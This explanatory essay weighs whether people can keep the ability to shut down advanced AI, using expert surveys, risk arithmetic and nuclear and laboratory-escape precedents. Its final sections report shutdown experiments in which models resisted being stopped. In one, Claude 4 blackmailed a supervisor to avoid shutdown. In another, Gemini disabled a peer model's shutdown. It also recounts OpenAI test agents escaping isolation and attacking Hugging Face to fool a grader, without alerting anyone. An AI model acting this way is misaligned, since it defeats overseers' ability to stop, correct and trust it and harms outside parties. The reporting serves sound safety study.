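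Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot have both complete control of an advanced AI and complete safety from it. He gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The passenger has less control as the car relies more on its own judgement. Under "explicit" control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under "aligned" control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to one. Under "delegated" control, it does not wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for them.

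Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control is a paradox in which a machine ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but the same is true of a soldier or a dog. An off-switch needs the machine to carry out only one order, "Stop", which contains no contradiction. Yampolskiy also demands 100 per cent certainty and concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, while granting that people can fully control simple systems such as a noughts-and-crosses program.

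Yampolskiy made a better argument in September 2026 on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He said that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", one that never makes a mistake however capable it becomes and whoever attacks it. This argument repeats the hazard calculation, but assumes that the hazard never falls far enough and that the first loss is always final. He defends the second assumption by comparing AI with people. Nobody has ever made a completely safe human being, he argues, but a group can restrain one person because people are roughly equal in power, which they would not be with a vastly more intelligent machine.

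That is a good reason for fear, but it doesn't prove that people will lose the ability to switch off advanced AI. Yampolskiy's near-certainty applies only if somebody builds general superintelligence. He wants a permanent ban on building it, and adds that "not doing things is very easy". Even Yudkowsky, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, warned against calling safe AI impossible. Such a claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it.

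### What experts expect, and how far apart they are

If no proof settles the matter, we can ask experts for their odds, but their answers vary widely. The most direct recent evidence is a survey of 111 American security specialists, conducted between April and July 2026 and reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year if the risk were constant. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, or 1.6 to 13 per cent a year on the same assumption. The respondents also split evenly, 39 per cent to 39, on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI of roughly human-level ability.

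The survey may overstate concern, because the researchers recruited people through professional networks and those already worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. All the respondents were based in the United States. "Outside human control" could also cover anything from an agent's brief escape to a permanent takeover. Many respondents presumably had milder cases in mind, because only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050. However, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the survey closed before the summer's loss-of-control incidents, which might otherwise have raised the estimates.

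Other groups gave lower figures for worse outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their mean was 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent on nearly the same question among people surveyed just before a discussion of the subject at Harvard. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference.

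Individual estimates of the chance that AI leads to "doom" cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several, though some people take "doom" to mean extinction and others a loss of control over society. Yampolskiy has said 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk about 20 and Dario Amodei 10 to 25, while LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10 to 20 per cent but calls any such number "a wild guess".

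*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" because experts disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will use them. Experts also disagree about which AI risks are most concerning. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked their top three concerns from 24 risks, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists.

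Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check, and the outcome of one is already known. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60 per cent. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts said 81 per cent and another quarter said only 30. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the problems, 14 years before the deadline. One result cannot show that a forecast of 30 per cent was unreasonable, but it does suggest that experts who expect to have decades to prepare the off-switch should allow for having much less time.

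### Are the numbers any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of this kind. They argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory of AI and society exists. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

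A good record on other questions can't show whom to trust either. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true odds of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster exaggerates every danger less likely than that, sometimes enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better. They also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

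This criticism applies strongly to anyone who treats 10 per cent as a measurement. It applies at least as strongly to the claim that people will always be able to switch off advanced AI, which amounts to a probability of 100 per cent and is based on no better method. It applies less to small and frequent failures, such as agents escaping from test environments, because researchers can measure how often those happen.

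Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader objected below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would raise it, and governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high.

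Governments have to make some judgement of the odds. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting.

### Decisions that do not depend on the odds

Certainty in either direction gives people less reason to protect the off-switch, although critics sometimes say that refusing to be certain is an excuse for inaction. Someone sure of always having the switch, or sure of losing it, would expect money spent on protecting it to make no difference. Protecting it makes sense for people who think their efforts could change the outcome. For example, cutting a constant annual risk of losing the switch from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise the chance of keeping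 it for a century from 37 to 61 per cent.

Many decisions are the same whether the chance of losing the ability to switch off advanced AI is 2 per cent or 50 per cent. A measure is worth paying for if it costs less than the harm from losing that ability, multiplied by the chance of losing it and by the share of that risk the measure removes. Suppose the loss would do $1 trillion of damage. This figure and those below are invented to show how the calculation works.

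| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth paying for if the chance of loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse shutdowns at large data centres | $100 million | One tenth | 0.1 per cent |
| Keep independent fallbacks for essential services | $1 billion | One tenth | 1 per cent |
| Slow the development of frontier models for six months | $20 billion | One fifth | 10 per cent |
| Halt that development for several years | $200 billion | One half | 40 per cent |

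Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 should both fund the rehearsals and the fallbacks. They could probably also agree to decide in advance who may order a shutdown, and to keep a record of where the most capable models run. They would disagree about slowing or halting development. MIRI's proposal includes both kinds of measure, because a government could build the capability to restrict AI even if it thought the risk was fairly low, and wait for stronger evidence before using it. Cheap measures also carry risks. A badly protected kill switch could let an attacker shut down a hospital's systems, and that danger should be weighed against the benefits.

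The results depend heavily on the figure for damage. If losing the switch would cost $10 trillion, every threshold in the table falls to a tenth of its value, and the six-month slowdown is worthwhile at 2 per cent. If the loss were infinitely bad, any precaution would be worth any amount of money, however small the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such reasoning and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this objection is weak because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply works for estimates of 2 per cent or more, but not for someone who thinks the probability is one in a million.

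People who agreed on the odds could still disagree about a halt, because they differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents what chance of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 per cent, set the limit below 1 per cent, while 12 per cent would accept a chance of 20 per cent or more, and about a quarter were too unsure to name a figure. Of the 56 people who gave both a limit and an estimate of the risk by 2050, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their own limit.

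## Whether AI differs from the catastrophic tools that already exist

Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely, partly because the technology has few precedents. The nearest are nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, which governments and scientists have tried to keep under control for decades. Some people find this history reassuring. They argue that humanity has kept control of weapons that could ruin it since 1945, so it can do the same with AI. The same history alarms others, because a hostile AI, or a person misusing AI, could use weapons and pathogens that already exist. Still others would shift effort from controlling AI to guarding warheads, pathogens and laboratories, which would remain dangerous even if someone switched off every AI system.

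### Locks and chains of command

Governments control nuclear weapons partly with permissive action links, locks that stop a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, where a host country's soldiers or an invading army might otherwise have seized a working bomb. Procedures add further protection. At a control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must each check that a launch order is genuine and then turn their keys at the same moment, and a crew at another centre must do the same.

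In practice, control was looser than this sounds. The armed forces long resisted the locks because they feared that a fault would disable weapons in a war, and in 1981 just over half of American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that until 1977 the Air Force set its Minuteman missile codes to eight zeros so that nobody would lack them in an emergency. The Air Force denies ever enabling a missile with such a code. The public learned only in 1998 that presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to at least Jimmy Carter had allowed some commanders to launch nuclear weapons on their own authority in certain circumstances.

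Off-switches for AI are likely to meet similar resistance. A hospital or an army that relies on an AI system will worry that a kill switch might go off by mistake when it needs the system most. Buyers may also distrust a switch installed by a foreign supplier. When American officials considered sharing their nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan, the Pakistanis worried that the locks would contain a kill switch the United States could operate.

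A good lock can keep whoever possesses a weapon from using it. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory but could not fire it, because Russia controlled the locks and the command system. An open-weight model has no comparable lock to keep whoever has a copy from running it.

### Three near misses

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A blast would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Both bombs were set to "safe", but the aircraft's break-up started the firing sequence in each. One failed to explode because its arming switch held, although switches of that type had failed in other incidents. The crash turned the other bomb's switch to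 "armed", but also broke the contacts the bomb needed to detonate. These details are from declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Less than three years before the crash, a briefing officer had assured Eisenhower that the probability of such an explosion "approaches zero".

Other near misses began with false alarms. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call reporting a Soviet missile attack. A second call put the number at 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski intended to ring the president, a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the calls to November 1979, when software simulating an attack somehow reached the live warning display. Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings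 and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) dates them to June 1980, when the warning system produced more false alarms.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter to expect more false alarms, but said that the people reading the data left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor cited by the National Security Archive, is less confident. He thinks nervous officials might have launched bombers or done something worse if a false alarm had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

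In September 1983, sunlight glinting off clouds triggered a false satellite alert of American missiles, as *5 Cold War Close Calls* explains. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer in charge that night, had to judge the alert and refused to pass it on. Kimball quotes his reasoning: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the think tank Chatham House, describes occasions when nuclear weapons were nearly used. It identifies at least 13 since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*, or about one every four years up to the report's publication. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, they created a risk of about 0.25 per cent a year. If the chance was 10 per cent, the yearly risk was about 2.5 per cent. Nobody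 knows which figure is closer, since officials caught every one in time.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

Under a statistical rule of thumb called the "rule of three", if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its chance in each trial is below about 3/*n*. For the 81 years since 1945, this gives an upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year. If the true risk were higher, a run of 81 peaceful years would happen less than one time in 20.

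| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of a further century without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 3.7 per cent | 5 per cent | 2 per cent |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, because at that risk the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is only about 1 in 5,000. But it gives little help in distinguishing a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent, and the difference matters a great deal over a century, as the earlier hazard calculations for AI showed. Establishing with the same confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

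The calculation also treats every year as equally dangerous, although 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, was surely more dangerous than most. Only the United States had the bomb for the first four years.

The record is also hard to interpret because only survivors can examine it. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 1 per cent yearly risk of a war that kills everyone, people would remain in about 443 of them after 81 years, and historians in all 443 would find no such war in their records. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, people would remain in about 922 worlds, and their historians would find the same. Philosophers disagree about how much such survivors can infer from their own existence.

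This problem would be severe for an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, but it is less serious for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Near misses leave witnesses, so they are better evidence than the absence of disaster alone.

Capable AI agents have a much shorter record than nuclear weapons. Even three years without a failure would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly risk of failure of up to 63 per cent. The reassuring argument therefore has to rest on AI's similarities to nuclear weapons.

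### Escapes from laboratories

The record with pathogens is worse. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of the disease. The virus matched a strain kept in a laboratory on the floor below. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat for more than a decade. After the SARS epidemic ended in 2003, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus in laboratories, and in Beijing it spread to others and killed one person. People still disagree about whether the Covid-19 pandemic began in a laboratory.

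Health officials contained the smallpox and SARS escapes by tracing the contacts of infected people and isolating them. Anthrax seldom passes from one person to another. But in 1977, an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned and spread around the world. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Its descendants circulated for about 30 years, and nobody found a way to stop them.

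An escaped pathogen is a closer precedent for AI than a warhead is, because pathogens and AI can both multiply beyond their makers' reach. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also escaped an environment meant to contain them. Laboratory escapes suggest that containment will sometimes fail even when staff know how dangerous the material is, and that people outside the laboratory need their own ways to detect and stop an escape.

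### Could AI use the existing tools to kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines the most extreme version of the alarming argument, that AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a local cutoff trivial, led the study and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by looking at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered whether AI could kill everyone, regardless of whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

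The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because people are numerous and widely scattered. A natural-seeming plague would not cause extinction either, because a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team could not rule out extinction by engineered pathogens. They judged that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but that deliberately mass-producing far more powerful greenhouse gases could. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", but notes that AI's role in it was unclear.

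According to the study, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, but that the extinction itself could not happen by accident.

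These findings weaken the claim that an AI would not need to invent anything. Of the three means, only the nuclear arsenal is ready for use, and it is the one RAND thinks would not kill everyone. However, existing weapons would be enough for a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people but left survivors.

An AI would also have to do much more to cause extinction than to stop people switching it off. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, points out that conquerors rarely kill everyone they mean to rule. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that took control in this way could decide later what to do with its subjects. The example is a speculative guide to AI, but it shows that RAND's question about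 extinction leaves out other ways of losing control. An AI whose only goal was to stay switched on would not need two of the four things on RAND's list, the aim of causing extinction and the ability to run without human maintainers, because it could keep those maintainers alive and at work. The Dutch got their country back because armies from outside defeated the occupiers, but after a worldwide loss of control there would be nobody outside to help.

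Another objection in the reply is that a superintelligence need not be limited to the three methods RAND thought of. That is fair, but an unknown fourth method is only a possibility until someone can explain at least roughly how it would work.

### Does AI help people misuse biology?

A person with bad intentions could be dangerous with an AI that has none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in a physical laboratory, of how much AI helps beginners. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the usual biological safety filters turned off.

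Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better at some of the separate tasks and generally got further before failing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

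The trial was too small to settle whether AI helps. Its designers had expected completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models it tested are also well over a year old, and its participants were beginners, whereas a trained biologist may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

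Many experts are reassured by the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and cannot easily get from text. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, the RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) think this reassurance is misplaced. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes do without expert training, though making an explosive takes different skills from growing a virus. The trial partly supports both views, since the beginners mastered cell culture far more often than its designers expected but then mostly failed at the later steps.

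Developers have become more cautious as their models have improved. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel types of these weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

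### Guarding the materials instead

If the danger lies in warheads and pathogens, people could focus on controlling those. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that heat the planet most and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures protect against terrorists and accidents as well as hostile AI, so they would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless. They also protect against copies of a model that nobody can shut down, because an AI or its user would still have to obtain the materials.

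Guarding dangerous materials can also make an off-switch more useful. If an attacker needs months to obtain them, investigators have that long to notice and cut off the AI that is helping. Vermeer also wants investment in AI safety research, but he opposes stopping AI development altogether because people would lose its benefits.

However, this approach would leave large gaps if it replaced an off-switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that blocking an essential step makes one route to disaster less likely, but that judging the overall risk also requires looking at the other routes and the weaknesses they share. Computers control many of the locks, alarms and stock records that protect dangerous materials, so an AI skilled at breaking into networks could threaten several of these safeguards at once. People could also lose influence over their economy and government, as Kulveit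 and colleagues fear, without anyone using nuclear or biological weapons. Removing every nuclear weapon would not help a country that could no longer run its power grid without AI.

### Safe when idle, useful when running

A nuclear weapon does its main job, deterring an enemy, while it sits unused. That is normally how it is kept, and it is also the safe state, so its owner loses little by leaving it there. A frontier model earns money or does useful work only while it runs, so its owner loses something every hour it is off.

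Reluctance to take a drastic step on uncertain evidence has protected people from nuclear war, but it could prevent them from shutting down an AI in time. Brzezinski and Petrov avoided disaster by waiting, and anyone who doubted the alarm had a good reason to do nothing. When an AI system seems to be misbehaving, waiting leaves it running. OpenAI tries to correct for this by requiring responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can quickly clear it. Chips that stop working without a regular signal would go further by making AI inoperable by default, like a locked warhead.

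Nuclear weapons are also easier to count than copies of an AI model. Making a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large factories, and after 81 years only nine countries have any. American and Russian inspectors have visited each other's bases to check the numbers. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Pathogens also multiply, but they need living hosts, and vaccines or immunity can stop them. A copied model needs chips to run, and people can count chips, so guarding the hardware is more promising than guarding the weights.

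Unlike a warhead, an AI agent might look for a way around its controls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that institutions using the same models may all fail together, whereas a fault in one bomb does not usually spread to others. It cautions that these properties are a reason to investigate and do not establish that a catastrophe will follow.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could start a retaliatory nuclear strike if it lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions. A few officers in a bunker still had to send the launch orders, according to the National Security Archive. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Sociable reports that one of the routes to nuclear use RAND examined was a government deliberately giving AI a role in that decision.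 The safety record of nuclear weapons depends heavily on people such as Petrov, so it offers little reassurance about a system in which AI has replaced them.

### The reply that AI is a normal science

Despite these differences, Gyges argues in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that AI is dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. On this view, societies should manage AI like other risky sciences, with safety tests, research and conditions for release, and a campaign for a complete ban would only make these measures harder to adopt.

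Gyges concedes that AI has no real equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples, which makes physical controls less effective or at least very different. But training a frontier model takes so much electricity and computing power that only a few dozen sites could do it, and perhaps five companies work at the frontier. Regulators would therefore have relatively few places to watch.

This is a good argument for controlling the training of new models while it is still expensive. It is a weaker argument for controlling existing models, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one. Gyges considers energy efficiency the weakest part of the case, since better algorithms or computers could let powerful systems grow with far fewer resources.

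Which controls from other sciences would work for AI matters more than whether AI differs from those sciences in kind or only in degree. AI companies could easily adopt the rule that two people must approve a dangerous action, and governments could require them to report near misses, as airlines do. Guarding a scarce material would work only as long as frontier AI needs scarce chips. The simplest protection for a warhead is to leave it switched off until someone needs it, but AI's owners have more reason to reject that control than any of the others.

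## How AI systems have behaved when told to stop

Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether current AI models accept being shut down. Some models have resisted, but researchers disagree about why.

### Palisade's shutdown test

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

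The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if that interfered with the task lowered its rate only to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

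Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under a stricter instruction. Palisade tried placing its instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), which may explain the difference. If so, whether a model obeys an order to stop could depend on where the order appears.

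Thorstad is not surprised that models resisted when nobody had told them to allow shutdown. The researchers had asked them to finish a task and had given them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one harmless task, and points out that the resistance came largely from Grok 4. That is true only when the models had been told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most of the time, and a real operator might not think to include it.

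### Were the instructions unclear?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which of two orders to follow. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar test, in which the team ran each version 1,000 times on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
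|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning came | 7 per cent |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84 per cent |
| Allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100 per cent |
| The same, but it would also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100 per cent |
| To shut down after it had finished the problems | 100 per cent |

This measure was stricter than Palisade's. A run counted as compliant only if the model's next step was to ask for the next problem, so a model that saved its work first counted as failing. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs, but it did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each, when they had the clearer instructions or had already finished the task.

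One reader thought the milder instruction was already clear enough, and asked why a pupil would hide a pen after a teacher had told the class to let anyone who comes in take their pens. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because the problems were very easy and the warning was dramatic, so the model often took the warning for part of the puzzle. This possibility appeared in Gemini's written reasoning in 33 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply without advance notice, and in 89 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply with notice.

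Palisade replied that unclear instructions "can't be the whole explanation", Live Science reports. In its follow-up tests, clearer wording mostly reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda report that the DeepMind team then tried Palisade's wording in DeepMind's test and found it less effective than the team's wording. They concede that both sets of results do not rule out a mild preference for survival, and that their instructions might fail in a modified test.

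DeepMind has the better explanation of this experiment. A strong drive to survive should not disappear when someone rewrites a sentence, especially if the new version tells the model that it will be wiped. But the result is less reassuring about safety, because by the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 in every million orders to stop.

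### Blackmail and the protection of other models

Another experiment fits the DeepMind explanation less well. Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 fictional emails that implied a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. As Thorstad recounts, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

A reader of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* pointed out that, in Anthropic's wider tests, most models resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same aims. An unfinished task cannot easily explain that. In their written reasoning, some models distrusted the description of the replacement, while others went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspected the cause was a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning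 and suspicion of the set-up.

Research published in 2026 by a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models also protect each other. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had previously had good interactions, according to Fortune (2026). Dawn Song, whose team ran the experiments, said the prompts had not stressed the importance of completing a task. That matters because a Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once prompts no longer stressed the goal. According to a second Fortune report (2026), the Berkeley and Santa Cruz team's possible explanations include patterns learned from human writing and a general aversion to harming other agents.

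Models' statements about being retired seem to have changed in the opposite direction. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) finds that newer models are significantly less averse to retirement than older ones, especially older Claude models. Starlight, who wrote the essay for a laboratory that objects to how companies retire models, suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developers. Or developers may have trained them to talk about retirement more calmly, but neither explanation shows how the models would act.

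These results cannot show whether shutdown resistance has risen or fallen since 2025, because each study used a different test. But research published in 2026 still found at least one model that would interfere with a shutdown under some conditions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without open internet access. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly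 persistent and did not intend to release.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks as intended. But they expected an automatic grader to check how they had got the answers, so they set out to learn about the grader and deceive it.

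METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and judged that about 60 per cent were mainly looking for information about the grader, while about 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The check the agents expected did not exist, and OpenAI's system would have accepted the answers they already had.

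The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but over 90 per cent of those already active on the message board joined quickly. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, suggested that this might be because training almost never gives models a chance to check in with people, let alone rewards them for doing so.

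These agents showed little sign of a drive to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Before one such experiment, another agent told the volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, so they had little to lose in terms of their task. One agent with a large amount of working time left hesitated, then agreed after others pressed it.

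### How long it took people to notice

People at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised them not to bother stopping it. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the affected system offline the next day, made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again.

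OpenAI had the authority and the technical means to stop the agents. In June its staff did not think stopping them was necessary, and in July they stopped them but did not keep them stopped.

The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible (Fortune, 2026). An alert about other activity on 19 July prompted an investigation, and on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to it.

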